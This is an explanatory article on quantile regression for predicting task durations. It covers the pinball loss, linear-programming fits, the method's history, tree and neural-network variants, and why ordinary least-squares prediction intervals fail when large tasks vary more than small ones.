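# Quantile regression for predicting how long tasks will take

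## Why is a single forecast of a task's duration not enough?

Quantile regression estimates chosen percentiles of an outcome, such as the 5th and the 95th, from facts known beforehand. Ordinary regression estimates the average outcome. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression in 1978. *Quantile Regression* (Koenker and Hallock, 2001) presents it as an extension of least squares from averages to several quantiles, with examples that include chief executives' pay and infants' birthweight. When fitted to records of past tasks, it gives a lower and an upper bound on how long a new task will take.

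Most plans rely on point forecasts, which give a single number as the predicted duration of a task. For example, a hospital books an operating room for three hours, or a programmer promises a feature in two days. A point forecast doesn't show how far off it may be. A planner given a forecast of 50 minutes cannot tell whether the task nearly always takes between 48 and 52 minutes or sometimes takes 25 and sometimes 75. The difference matters because only the more variable task needs a long gap after it in the schedule.

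### Means, medians and other quantiles

Suppose five similar tasks took 20, 30, 40, 50 and 160 minutes. Their mean is 60 minutes, and their median, the middle value, is 40. The difference is entirely due to the slowest task. If it had taken 60 minutes, the mean would also have been 40.

The median is a quantile. Every quantile has a level, written τ (tau), which is the share of outcomes that should fall at or below the quantile. The median has τ = 0.5 and the 95th percentile has τ = 0.95. Among the five tasks above, the quantile at τ = 0.8 is 50 minutes, because four of the five took 50 minutes or less.

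People who ask for "an estimate" seldom say which of these numbers they want, and this matters when someone later checks the estimates against what happened. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset price and scored three imaginary forecasters on it. One knew how the prices arose and always forecast the true mean for the day. An optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the well-informed forecaster had the lowest average squared error, but the pessimist had a slightly lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97).

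This happens because the mean minimizes expected squared error, while the median minimizes expected absolute error. In this simulation, the median was less than half the mean. When Gneiting had a forecaster issue the median instead, the absolute error fell to 0.86, lower than the pessimist's. A manager who grades staff on the average absolute error of their time estimates is therefore rewarding them for giving medians, perhaps unknowingly.

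### Why durations lean to the right

The gap between mean and median matters for tasks because durations are usually right-skewed, with most values fairly close together and a long tail of high ones. This is partly because a 50-minute task can overrun by two hours but cannot finish two hours early. Delays also tend to multiply a task's length rather than add a fixed amount to it. If a 60-minute task is as likely to double in length because of a complication as to halve because of a lucky break, it will take either 120 or 30 minutes, an average of 75. The longer a task stays open, the more time there also is for something else to interrupt it.

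Analysts often describe such data with the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. *Operating-Room scheduling under uncertainty*, which fits this model to synthetic surgery records, gives the median duration as exp(μ) and the mean as exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. The mean is always higher than the median, by about 13% when σ = 0.5, and the gap widens as durations become more variable.

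Real surgery times have the same shape. *Development and Validation of a Next-Generation Time-Driven Activity-Based Costing Model* (Yoshihara and Kim, 2026) analysed 4,674 gastrointestinal operations at a Japanese hospital. Patients spent an average of 221 minutes in the operating room. The shortest case was 206 minutes below that average, and the longest was 789 minutes above it.

Software work looks similar, at least where developers have logged it. In the data set behind *Why software projects take longer than you think* (2019), the median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1, but the mean ratio was 1.81. The typical estimate was right, but the worst overruns pulled the average far above it. In January 2026 the blog that carries *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) published figures for 1,525 tasks that developers had estimated at one hour. Of these, 26%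 took less than an hour, 44% took an hour and 30% took more, so the median was one hour. The mean was 1.6 hours and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 7.1 hours, which is possible only if a few of the tasks took a very long time.

### From a single number to bounds

Better forecasting does not remove the problem. Suppose a planner somehow knew the exact median duration of every kind of task. Half of all tasks would still run longer than forecast, because that is what a median is. (The one-hour software tasks overran less often only because so many developers logged exactly one hour, and a task that ties with its forecast does not exceed it.)

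Scheduling software on shared supercomputers stops any job that reaches its time limit, so a limit based on a low forecast can end a job before it finishes. Xu, Papka and Lan (2026) warn in *SafeWall* that a predictor can fit past jobs well and still underestimate nearly half of them. The underestimation rate is the share of tasks that run longer than the forecast or recommended time. Forecasting the mean lowers this rate only a little. Yoshihara and Kim planned two years of operations using the average room time for each type of operation over the previous three years, and 43.6% of the operations overran. A rate below half is expected with a right-skewed distribution, but this one is probably still too high for most hospitals to plan safely.

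The planner needs a prediction bound, which is a value that a new task's duration should stay below (an upper bound) or above (a lower bound) with a stated probability. An upper bound at τ = 0.95 is a duration that 95 tasks in 100 should not exceed. Together with a lower bound at τ = 0.05, it forms a 90% prediction interval, with 5% of tasks expected to fall below the interval and 5% above. The choice of levels depends on how harmful an overrun is compared with idle time.

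Anyone can also check bounds by measuring their coverage, which is the share of new tasks whose durations fall inside the interval, or on the right side of a single bound. Casual Inference's tutorial *Flexible prediction intervals* uses quantile regression to fit a 90% interval to 250 invented sales records, and finds 89.6% of the records inside it. This test is lenient because the interval was fitted to the same records, and a fairer test would use tasks left out of the fitting.

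### What regression adds

So far every task of a given kind has had the same forecast. Regression means fitting a formula that predicts an outcome from other recorded facts, called predictors. The predictors might be the task's size, the number of files it involves and the experience of the person doing it. A fitted formula could be "5 minutes, plus 8 for each unit of size, plus 2 for each file, minus 1 for each year of experience". The multipliers 8, 2 and −1 are its coefficients.

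Ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard method, chooses the coefficients that give the smallest sum of squared errors on past tasks. It therefore estimates the conditional mean, which is the average duration among tasks with the same predictor values. Ridge regression also estimates an average, but it adds a penalty on large coefficients, which pulls them towards zero and makes them less erratic.

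Quantile regression estimates a conditional quantile, which is the quantile of duration among tasks with the same predictor values. It does this by minimising the pinball loss, an error measure that weights forecasts that are too low differently from those that are too high.

Two features of task records make the choice between these methods matter. One is heteroscedasticity, which means that the spread around the forecast changes with the predictors, as when large tasks vary more than small ones. Yoshihara and Kim sorted their operations into three ranks of complexity. The median room time was 108 minutes in the simplest rank and 356 in the most complex. The standard deviation was a smaller percentage of the mean for complex operations (34%, against 52% for simple ones), but it was much larger in minutes. If the medians roughly equal the means, it rises from about 55 minutes to about 120.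 A fixed buffer would be too long for the simple operations, too short for the complex ones, or both.

Multicollinearity is strong correlation among the predictors. Large tasks usually touch many files, so the records contain few of the tasks needed to separate the effect of size from that of file count, such as large tasks with few files or small tasks with many. Fitting the model to one batch of records might give 8 minutes per unit of size and 2 per file, and fitting it to the next might give 3 and 7, even though both formulas give nearly the same forecast for a typical task. Analysts usually use ridge regression in this situation.

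### The next task and the average task

Statistical software often prints two intervals beside a regression forecast, and planners can easily pick the wrong one. A confidence interval is a range for the average outcome at given values of the predictors, while a prediction interval is a range for one new outcome. Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on regression with a single predictor, uses the example of skin cancer mortality and latitude. At 40 degrees north, the fitted rate is about 150 deaths per 10 million people, and the 95% confidence interval for the average rate is 144.6 to 155.6. The 95% prediction interval for a single location at that latitude is about seven times as wide, from 111.2 to 188.9.

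The formulas differ by a single term. Write ŷ for the fitted value at predictor value x, n for the number of past records, x̄ for the average of their predictor values, and s for the typical size of the errors around the fitted line. The multiplier t depends on the confidence level and on n. Then let

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where the sum runs over all past records. The two intervals are

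confidence interval: ŷ ± t × s × √h

prediction interval: ŷ ± t × s × √(1 + h)

The quantity h measures how uncertain the fitted line is at x. It grows as x moves away from the centre of the past records and shrinks as records accumulate. With enough data, both h and the width of the confidence interval come close to zero. The prediction interval stops shrinking at about ŷ ± t × s, because the 1 under its square root represents the variation of individual outcomes around their average. More records therefore help a planner estimate the average more precisely, but they don't reduce the variation between individual tasks.

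Penn State also warns that the prediction interval depends strongly on normally distributed errors, even with a large sample, whereas a large sample keeps the confidence interval usable when the errors are far from normal. Both formulas also require the errors to have the same spread everywhere. Task durations often violate both the normality and equal-spread conditions, which is a major reason to estimate the bounds directly.

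### An example to carry through

The example below uses made-up tasks of sizes x from 1 to 10, with all ten sizes equally common. A task of size x takes 10x minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 3x minutes, and for simplicity the durations at each size are normally distributed. Since 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, the 5th percentile for size x is 10x − 1.645 × 3x, or about 5.07x minutes, and the 95th percentile is about 14.93x minutes.

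| Size | Mean (min) | Standard deviation (min) | 5th percentile (min) | 95th percentile (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 5 | 50 | 15 | 25 | 75 |
| 10 | 100 | 30 | 51 | 149 |

For a task of size 5, the best point forecast is 50 minutes, which is both the mean and the median duration. But the 90% range runs from about 25 to 75 minutes. Only about a quarter of such tasks finish within five minutes of the forecast, and another quarter take more than an hour.

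Suppose the planner has records of 100 past tasks of size 5, with the mean and spread just given. The 90% confidence interval for their average duration runs from about 47.5 to 52.5 minutes. With 10,000 records, it would narrow to about 49.75 to 50.25 minutes. The prediction interval is about 25 to 75 minutes in both cases. If the planner mistook the confidence interval for a range of likely durations and set aside 52.5 minutes per task, 43% of these tasks would overrun.

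The example also shows why the quantile has to be conditional on task size. Across all ten sizes, the 95th percentile is about 118 minutes. That is far too high as an upper bound for a task of size 1, for which 15 minutes would be enough. It is too low for tasks of size 10, since 27% of them would exceed it.

Real durations are more skewed than a normal distribution, which even allows a duration below zero, although here the chance is only about 4 in 10,000. If the size-5 tasks followed a lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, their median would be about 48 minutes and their 90% range about 30 to 78. The difference is larger further out in the tail, where the slowest 1% of tasks would take at least 95 minutes instead of 85.

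## How does quantile regression turn past durations into bounds?

A planner with records of many identical tasks could find an upper bound by sorting the durations and taking the value that 95% of them do not exceed. This does not work when tasks differ in size, file count and other predictors, because few past tasks match the new one on all of them. Quantile regression instead finds the bound by minimising a loss function, which gives the same answer for identical tasks and also works when the forecast depends on predictors.

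### The pinball loss

Write y for the actual duration of a task and q for its forecast. At quantile level τ, the pinball loss is

τ × (y − q) if the task takes longer than the forecast

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if it takes less time, or exactly as long

At τ = 0.7, each hour a task overruns adds 0.7 to the loss, and each hour it finishes early adds 0.3. At τ = 0.95, an hour of overrun adds 19 times as much as an hour of finishing early. At τ = 0.5, the two add the same amount and the loss is half the absolute error, which is why minimising absolute error gives the median.

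Suppose five similar tasks took 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 hours, and the planner wants a single forecast at τ = 0.7. The table gives the loss on each task for four candidate forecasts.

| Forecast (hours) | 2-hour task | 3-hour task | 4-hour task | 6-hour task | 20-hour task | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.4 | 11.2 | 13.5 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 9.8 | 12.5 |
| 7 (the mean) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 9.1 | 13.0 |
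| 20 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0 | 19.5 |

The forecast of 6 hours has the lowest total. It is also the quantile at τ = 0.7, since 80% of the tasks took 6 hours or less and only 60% took 4 hours or less.

No forecast outside the table does better. As the forecast rises from 4 hours towards 6, the three shorter tasks each add 0.3 per hour to the total and the two longer ones each take off 0.7, so the total falls by 0.5 per hour. Above 6 hours, four tasks are shorter and only one is longer, and the total rises by 0.5 per hour. (At τ = 0.6 the two effects cancel exactly between 4 and 6 hours, and every forecast in that range has a total loss of 12. By convention the smallest one counts as the quantile.)

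The best forecast depends on how many tasks fall on each side of it, not on how far away they are. If the slowest task had taken 200 hours instead of 20, the mean would have risen from 7 hours to 43, but the best forecast at τ = 0.7 would still be 6. Extreme durations can affect the forecast more when τ is near 0 or 1. At τ = 0.95, the best forecast for five records is the slowest task's duration, so the upper bound would have risen from 20 hours to 200.

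### Why the minimum is a quantile

The same counting argument works for a whole distribution of durations. Let f(y) be the probability density of the durations and F(q) the share of tasks that take q or less. The expected loss of a forecast q is

L(q) = (1 − τ) ∫ (q − y) f(y) dy over y < q, plus τ ∫ (y − q) f(y) dy over y > q

Raising q slightly increases the loss at the rate 1 − τ for the share F(q) of tasks below it, and reduces it at the rate τ for the share 1 − F(q) above it. The boundary between the two integrals also moves, but the loss there is zero, so this has no effect. The derivative is therefore

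L′(q) = (1 − τ) F(q) − τ (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ

The slope of the expected loss is negative when the share of tasks that finish within the forecast q, written F(q), is less than τ, and positive when it is greater. The expected loss is therefore lowest where F(q) = τ, which is the definition of the τ-quantile.

The derivation also ties τ to how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. Koenker's textbook *Quantile Regression* (2005) gives the example of someone for whom each unit of underestimation is three times as bad as a unit of overestimation. That person should forecast the 75th percentile (τ = 0.75), because the actual value is then three times as likely to fall below the forecast as above it.

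### Fitting a line

To include predictors, quantile regression replaces the single number q with a formula such as b₀ + b₁x, where x is the size of the task. It then chooses the coefficients b₀ and b₁ that give the lowest total pinball loss over all past tasks. Each further predictor adds a term with its own coefficient. Only the loss differs from OLS, but that makes the calculation quite different. OLS can be solved exactly with matrix algebra. That method doesn't work for the pinball loss, which has a kink at zero and so has no derivative there.

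The solution is to rewrite the problem as a linear programme, which means finding the lowest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints. For each past task i, let uᵢ be the time by which it ran over the line and vᵢ the time by which it finished under it. The programme is

minimise Σ [τ uᵢ + (1 − τ) vᵢ]

subject to yᵢ = b₀ + b₁xᵢ + uᵢ − vᵢ, with uᵢ ≥ 0 and vᵢ ≥ 0 for every task

At the minimum, one of uᵢ and vᵢ is always zero, and the other is the size of the error. The constraints allow both to be positive, but then subtracting the same small amount from each would still satisfy the equation and would lower the total.

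With 1,000 past tasks and two coefficients, the programme has 2,002 unknowns and 1,000 equations, which computers solve easily. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig created in 1947, moves from corner to corner of the region that the constraints allow until no neighbouring corner is better. Interior-point algorithms move through the inside of the region instead. Koenker's software page offers code for both.

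The best corner normally gives a line that passes exactly through as many past tasks as the line has coefficients. For example, a line with an intercept and one slope passes through two tasks, and the other tasks affect it only by whether they lie above or below it.

The formula can be useful without being exactly right. In *Mostly Harmless Econometrics*, Angrist and Pischke (2009) point out that the original 1978 work assumed that the true conditional quantiles were linear, but that the method is worth using whether or not one believes this. A planner who sees a bend in the records can add predictors such as x² or log x. The formula is then a curve in x but still linear in its coefficients, so the same programme solves it.

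### How many past tasks lie below the line

Because the model has an intercept, a line fitted at τ = 0.95 should have about 95% of the past tasks below it. Suppose that N of the n past tasks lie strictly below the fitted line and p lie exactly on it, where p is the number of coefficients. Changing the intercept moves the whole line up or down, and this cannot reduce the loss because the fitted line already minimizes it.

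Moving it up by a small amount adds 1 − τ for each of the N + p tasks on or below it and saves τ for each of the others. For this not to lower the total, N + p must be at least τn. By the same reasoning, moving it down cannot help only if N is at most τn. Dividing by n gives the condition that Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, states as

N/n ≤ τ ≤ (N + p)/n

With 200 past tasks, three coefficients and τ = 0.95, between 187 and 190 of those tasks must lie strictly below the fitted line. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but only for the tasks used in the fitting. The share of new tasks below the line is often smaller.

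The line's slope gives a second condition. At the minimum, changing the slope cannot lower the loss, so the tasks above and below the line must also balance when each is weighted by its size. A line that is far too high for small tasks and too low for large ones cannot meet both conditions.

In the running example, a flat upper bound of 118 minutes covers 95% of all tasks, but 86% of the tasks that exceed it are of size 9 or 10. A bound of 14.93x minutes for a task of size x covers 95% of tasks at every size. Because overall coverage is the same for both bounds, it can't show which is better, so analysts usually compare quantile forecasts by their pinball loss. The average loss here is 3.9 minutes for the flat bound and 1.7 for the sloping one.

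### Two fits make an interval

A 90% prediction interval takes two separate fits to the same records, one at τ = 0.05 for the lower bound and one at τ = 0.95 for the upper. For a new task, the planner puts its predictor values into both formulas. With enough records from the running example, the fitted lines would be close to

lower bound: 5.1x minutes

upper bound: 14.9x minutes

*Quantile methods* (Arellano, 2009) gives a formula that produces these slopes. It applies when the outcome's distribution keeps the same shape while its centre and spread change with the predictors. The conditional τ-quantile is then μ(x) + σ(x) × z, where μ(x) is the mean at x, σ(x) is the standard deviation at x, and z is the τ-quantile of the distribution after rescaling it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the running example, μ(x) is 10x, σ(x) is 3x and z is −1.645 or 1.645, so the two slopes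 are 10 ± 3 × 1.645.

Each extra unit of size therefore raises the lower bound by about 5 minutes, the median by 10 and the upper bound by 15. If the spread were the same at every size, all three lines would have a slope of 10. Comparing slopes across quantile levels is a simple check for heteroscedasticity.

Each predictor has a separate coefficient in each bound. A year of experience might take 1 minute off the median duration but 4 minutes off the upper bound, if experienced people mainly avoid the worst delays. A regression for the average would show only one effect of experience.

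Mayr, Hothorn and Fenske (2012), in *Prediction intervals for future BMI values of individual children*, fitted the two ends of each interval directly as quantiles. The usual method is to forecast the mean and add the same margin on both sides, but they rejected it for their records of 2,007 German children because body mass index is skewed and the skew changes with age. Fitting quantiles let the interval's length differ from child to child and its two sides differ from each other. The same approach suits durations, because their upper tail is usually longer. In practice, the widths can vary a great deal. Meinshausen (2006), in *Quantile Regression Forests*, found that the next day's ozone level was five times easier to predict on some days than on others.

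Bounds far out in the tails are harder to estimate than the median, since few past tasks lie near them. For n tasks with the same predictor values, Arellano gives a large-sample result that makes the standard error of an estimated quantile about

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(q)

where f(q) is the density of durations at the quantile. With 100 past tasks of size 5 from the running example, this is about 1.9 minutes for the median and 3.2 minutes for the 95th percentile. A regression line does better than this at any one size because it also draws on tasks of other sizes, but its outer quantiles are still the least certain. Because the two bounds come from separate fits, nothing prevents the lines from crossing either, although they seldom do so in the middle of the data.

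### Taking logarithms

Analysts often fit a model to the logarithm of duration and convert the forecasts back. This works for quantiles because taking logarithms keeps durations in the same order. A task that stays below its bound in log hours therefore also stays below the converted bound in hours. If 95% of tasks have a log duration below 3, then 95% of them take less than exp(3), or about 20 hours. The same holds for any transformation that never reverses the order of two durations.

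Exponentiating the median of log durations gives the median duration, but the same step does not work for the mean. For five tasks that took 2, 3, 4, 6 and 20 hours, the median of the natural logarithms is log 4, and exponentiating it gives the correct median, 4 hours. The mean of the logarithms is 1.593, and exponentiating it gives 4.9 hours. This is below the true mean of 7 hours because the logarithm shrinks the 20-hour task much more than the others.

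When durations follow a lognormal distribution, exponentiating the mean of their logarithms gives the median duration. The logarithms are normally distributed, so their mean equals their median, and exponentiating preserves the median. In *Percentages of Cases in Operating Rooms of Sufficient Duration*, Titler, Dexter and Epstein (2021) fitted a lognormal distribution to the times of 99 robot-assisted prostate operations. Exponentiating the mean log time gave a median of 274 minutes, and the 5th percentile was 176 minutes. These figures imply that σ, the standard deviation of the log times, is about 0.27, so the mean is about 284 minutes and the 95th percentile about 427.

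A ten-minute gap between median and mean is small for an operation of that length. *What Is the Best Point Forecast?* (Rostami-Tabar, 2026) gives a more variable lognormal example, with a mean of about 4.5 and a median of about 2.5. Someone who used OLS on log durations in such a case and exponentiated the result would get a forecast 44% below the mean, and might mistake it for the mean.

According to the documentation of fable, a forecasting package for the programming language R, converting a forecast back to its original scale usually gives a median, which the package adjusts to give a mean. Quantiles don't need this adjustment. Users of such packages need to check whether they have a median or a mean.

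Logarithms suit durations for other reasons too. An exponentiated bound can never be negative, whereas a straight line for the lower bound can fall below zero for small tasks. Delays that multiply a task's length become additions on the log scale, which a linear formula can represent. In the running example, every quantile is proportional to size, so the two spreading bounds become parallel lines with a slope of 1 on a graph of log duration against log size. Zero has no logarithm, so a common choice for records that contain durations of zero is log(y + 1), which also preserves the order of the durations.

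Fitting log duration will still give a different result from fitting duration in hours, unless there are many records and both formulas are flexible enough. A straight line for log duration is a curve in hours, and the pinball loss on the log scale measures errors as ratios rather than hours.

An analyst who is confident that durations are lognormal could skip quantile regression and calculate the bounds from the mean and standard deviation of their logarithms. Titler and colleagues report earlier work by Strum and colleagues on 1,580 combinations of anaesthetic and surgical procedure. The lognormal distribution fitted better than the normal in 269 of them and worse in 66, while most of the rest had too few cases to tell. For one common procedure, 10% of the 241 recorded operations took 59 minutes or less. The estimate of this percentile was 51 minutes under the lognormal model and 29 under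 the normal model. The lognormal estimate was much closer but still 8 minutes too low, and with 241 records one could have read the percentile directly from the data.

### From Boscovich to 1978

Regression that minimizes absolute errors is older than least squares. In the 1750s the Jesuit scholar Roger Boscovich wanted to know how far the earth bulges at the equator. He had five measurements of the length of one degree of latitude, taken at places from Quito to Lapland, and expected them to lie near a straight line when plotted against the squared sine of the latitude. At first he drew all ten lines through pairs of points and averaged their slopes, one of which had the wrong sign.

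Boscovich's second proposal, which *On Boscovich's Estimator* (Koenker and Bassett, 1985) dates to 1757, was to choose the line with the smallest sum of absolute errors among those whose errors sum to zero. The zero-sum condition forces the line through the average of the data, so the method mixes mean and median. According to Koenker's textbook, quantile regression on the same five points selects only four of the ten lines that pass through two of them. The line through Quito and Rome is the solution for every τ below 0.21, and the line through Lapland and the Cape of Good Hope for every τ above 0.78.

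Pierre-Simon Laplace later showed that the median minimises the sum of absolute errors, but he had no way to use this criterion to fit a line with many predictors. Known methods could fit such a line by least squares, which Legendre published in 1805. Stephen Portnoy argues in *The shock of the mean* (Significance, 2018) that this convenience, together with Gauss's reputation, did more to make least squares popular than any statistical advantage. Gauss knew that a line fitted by minimising absolute errors passes exactly through some of the observations, and that the others affect it only by being above or below it. He apparently thought this a reason to avoid the method, although the second property makes it resistant to extreme values.

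In 1888 Francis Edgeworth dropped Boscovich's condition and minimised the absolute errors over both the intercept and the slope, which is modern median regression. His geometric procedure was awkward even with one predictor, and he admitted that it required "the attention of a mathematician". The method was not used until the 1950s, when researchers recognised the problem as a linear programme.

Even then, as far as Koenker knows, nobody thought of fitting any quantile except the median. He and Bassett began to do so in the mid-1970s. In *Regression Quantiles* (1978), they showed that the minimisation that defines ordinary quantiles extends to linear models for any quantile, and worked out how the estimates vary in large samples. They also proposed estimators that performed nearly as well as least squares when errors were normal and much better for many other error distributions.

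### Trees and neural networks

Any method that learns by reducing a loss can use the pinball loss to forecast a quantile, even if its formula isn't linear.

Gradient boosting builds a forecast by adding up many small decision trees, each of which groups tasks using questions such as "is the size above 5?". It starts with the same forecast for every task. At each step, it gives each task a target for how its forecast should change to lower the loss, fits a new tree to those targets, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the forecasts. With the pinball loss at τ = 0.95, the target is +0.95 for a task that ran longer than its current forecast and −0.05 for any other task. The new tree therefore raises the forecasts in groups where more than 5% of tasks overrun and lowers them where fewer do.

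Mayr and colleagues used an easily interpreted version of boosting. At each step, it updates the effect of only the predictor that helps most, and it stops early. Predictors that never help enough stay out of the formula, so the method can handle more predictors than past cases.

scikit-learn's *Prediction Intervals for Gradient Boosting Regression* tests ordinary boosted trees on 1,000 invented observations with skewed noise whose spread grows with the predictor. It fits three models with the pinball loss, at τ = 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, and a fourth with squared error. On held-out observations, the model for the 95th percentile had an average pinball loss of 0.36 at that level, compared with 0.62 for the squared-error model. Its mean squared error was about five times as high, as one would expect from a forecast meant to be too high 95% of the time.

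On the observations used for fitting, the median model had a higher squared error than the model trained on squared error (9.8 against 7.8), but on the held-out observations it had a lower one (5.9 against 6.7). The squared-error model had adapted too closely to a few extreme values. With skewed data, a median fit may therefore predict new cases better than a least-squares fit, even when judged by squared error, though this is one small simulation.

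A neural network can produce several quantiles at once. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of networks from the monitoring company Datadog that forecast series such as processor use and response times. For every future time step, each network forecasts nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and it trains on the average of their pinball losses. The earlier version assumed a particular family of distributions, and its training became unstable as the models grew. The new version sorts its nine outputs so that a higher level never has a lower forecast. Khwaja and colleagues report that outputs of this kind are now standard in the leading general-purpose forecasting networks. The widest interval these levels can give is 80%, so a planner who needs the 95th percentile would have to train a network with that level included.

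The pinball loss makes training harder in one respect, because its derivative depends only on the sign of the error. A forecast that is ten hours too low produces the same correction as one that is an hour too low, whereas under squared error the correction would be ten times as strong. Partly for this reason, Khwaja and colleagues changed the algorithm that adjusts their network's weights.

Quantile regression forests, which Meinshausen introduced, use a random forest instead of minimising the pinball loss. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the records. A quantile forest keeps every duration in each final group, or leaf, of a tree, whereas an ordinary forest stores only the average. To forecast a new task, it finds the task's leaf in each tree and gives equal weight to the past tasks there. It then averages the weights over all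 trees and calculates the quantiles of the weighted durations.

Suppose a forest has only two trees. In the first, the new task shares a leaf with past tasks that took 3, 4, 6 and 20 hours. In the second, it shares a leaf with only the 4-hour and 6-hour tasks. Averaged across the two trees, the weights are 1/8 for the 3-hour task, 3/8 each for the 4-hour and 6-hour tasks, and 1/8 for the 20-hour task. The weighted mean is 6.6 hours, the quantile at τ = 0.7 is 6 hours, and the quantile at τ = 0.95 is 20 hours. Real forests have hundreds of trees and more tasks in each leaf.

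A forest computes all quantiles from one set of weights, so they cannot cross, and adding levels takes almost no extra computation. However, the upper bound can never exceed the longest recorded duration. For a task larger than any past one, a linear formula can extend the trend, but a forest treats the task like the largest ones in the records.

The technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026) compares several of these methods by their average pinball loss at levels from 0.1 to 0.9 on a public collection of data tables. The methods include linear quantile regression, boosted trees, quantile forests and TabPFN-3 itself, a pretrained neural network that predicts a whole distribution. TabPFN-3 had the lowest loss. The comparison does not cover the 95th percentile, which is often used as an upper bound for durations, and where every method has fewer past tasks to learn from.

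## How do least-squares intervals compare when large tasks vary more?

When large tasks vary more than small ones, the standard prediction interval that most statistical software reports with an OLS fit is too wide for small tasks and too narrow for large ones. OLS and quantile regression give nearly the same bounds when durations are normally distributed with the same spread at every task size.

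### The OLS prediction interval

Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* writes the interval in a form that works for any number of predictors:

ŷ ± t × √(s² + SE²)

Here ŷ is the fitted duration of the new task. The error variance s² measures how far individual tasks fall from the fitted line. It equals the sum of the squared residuals divided by n − p, where a residual is a past task's actual duration minus its fitted one, n is the number of past tasks, and p is the number of coefficients. SE is the standard error of ŷ, which measures how much ŷ would typically vary from one batch of records to another. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution. For a 90% interval, it is 1.66 with 100 records and two coefficients, and it approaches 1.645 as the number of records grows.

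With one predictor, SE² equals s²h, where h, defined earlier, grows with the distance between the new task's size and the average size. With several predictors, h becomes x₀′(X′X)⁻¹x₀, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto show. The vector x₀ holds the new task's predictor values, and the matrix X holds those of the past tasks.

Only SE depends on which task the planner is forecasting, and it is usually much smaller than s, so the interval's width is almost constant. If the planner in the running example has 100 records, ten of each size, the interval is only 1.2% wider at size 10 than in the middle of the range. It is the same width at sizes 1 and 10, because both are equally far from the average size, even though durations at size 10 have ten times the standard deviation of those at size 1.

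The same thing happens in the skin cancer example from Penn State. Moving from 40 degrees north, close to the average latitude in the data, to 28 degrees north widens the 95% confidence interval from 11 to 30 deaths per 10 million. The prediction interval widens only from 78 to 82.

### Coefficients, standard errors and interval width

Heteroscedasticity leaves the OLS coefficients unbiased. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the recorded durations, and the weights depend only on task sizes. If the errors average zero at every size, their weighted sum also averages zero, even when the errors vary more at some sizes than at others. The fitted line in the running example is therefore right on average.

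The usual standard errors of the coefficients are no longer valid, because their formula assumes that every error has the same variance. According to the University of Michigan's *STATS 413*, they can be too large or too small. In the running example with 100 records, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.65 minutes per unit of size for the slope, when the true figure is 0.70, and about 4.0 minutes for the intercept, when the true figure is 2.7. The slope's standard error is too small because the slope depends heavily on the largest tasks, which vary most, while the intercept's is too large because the intercept depends more on small tasks, which vary little.

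The prediction interval has the wrong width because its main term, s², is an average over tasks of all sizes. This makes the interval too wide for small tasks and too narrow for large ones. More records don't help, since they only make the estimate of this average more precise.

Analysts often respond to heteroscedasticity with robust standard errors, which White (1980), in *A Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator and a Direct Test for Heteroskedasticity*, introduced to economists. If task i has error variance σᵢ², the true variance of the fitted slope is

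Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²σᵢ² / [Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]²

The individual variances σᵢ² are unknown, so the robust formula uses each task's squared residual instead. A single squared residual is a very poor estimate of that task's variance, but the formula uses only a weighted sum of the squared residuals, which becomes accurate as records accumulate.

This correction changes SE but not s², so it hardly affects the prediction interval. In the running example with 100 records, it would widen the 90% interval at size 10 from about ±31.4 minutes to ±31.9, while the correct width is about ±49.

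Cameron (2022), in *Analysis of Economics Data*, uses the real sale prices of 29 houses as an example. The 95% prediction interval for one house is $204,255 to $311,126 with the usual standard errors and $204,178 to $311,203 with robust ones. Cameron notes that forecasting an individual house's price also requires estimating the error variance at that house's predictor values, but uses the pooled variance again because it is simplest.

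King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, found that 66% of the regression articles in the *American Political Science Review* between 2009 and 2012 reported robust standard errors. When the spread is uneven, a regression model with these standard errors can still estimate a coefficient correctly, but its estimate of the probability that a candidate wins an election can be badly biased. A planner who asks how likely a task is to take more than three hours has the same problem. King and Roberts recommend treating a gap between the usual and robust standard errors as a sign that the model needs changing.

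### Coverage by task size

With many records from the running example, s² approaches the average of the variances at the ten sizes. The variance at size x is 9x², so the average is 346.5 and s is 18.6 minutes. Multiplying by 1.645 gives an OLS interval of about ±30.6 minutes at every size. The table compares this interval with the true percentiles, which quantile regression would approach with the same records.

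| Size | OLS 90% interval (min) | OLS coverage | Tasks above the OLS upper bound | True 5th to 95th percentile (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −21 to 41 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 5 to 15 |
| 4 | 9 to 71 | 98.9% | 0.5% | 20 to 60 |
| 6 | 29 to 91 | 91.1% | 4.4% | 30 to 90 |
| 8 | 49 to 111 | 79.8% | 10.1% | 41 to 119 |
| 10 | 69 to 131 | 69.3% | 15.4% | 51 to 149 |

The OLS interval is about right at size 6. At size 1 it extends below zero, and its upper bound is nearly three times too high. At size 10, tasks take longer than the upper bound 15% of the time, three times as often as the planner intended, and overruns on these large tasks disrupt a schedule most.

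OLS coverage averages 89.5% over all ten sizes, so checking only overall coverage would miss the fault. Checking small and large tasks separately reveals it. The pinball loss at τ = 0.95 also reveals it, averaging 2.2 minutes for the OLS upper bound and 1.7 for the true 95th percentile.

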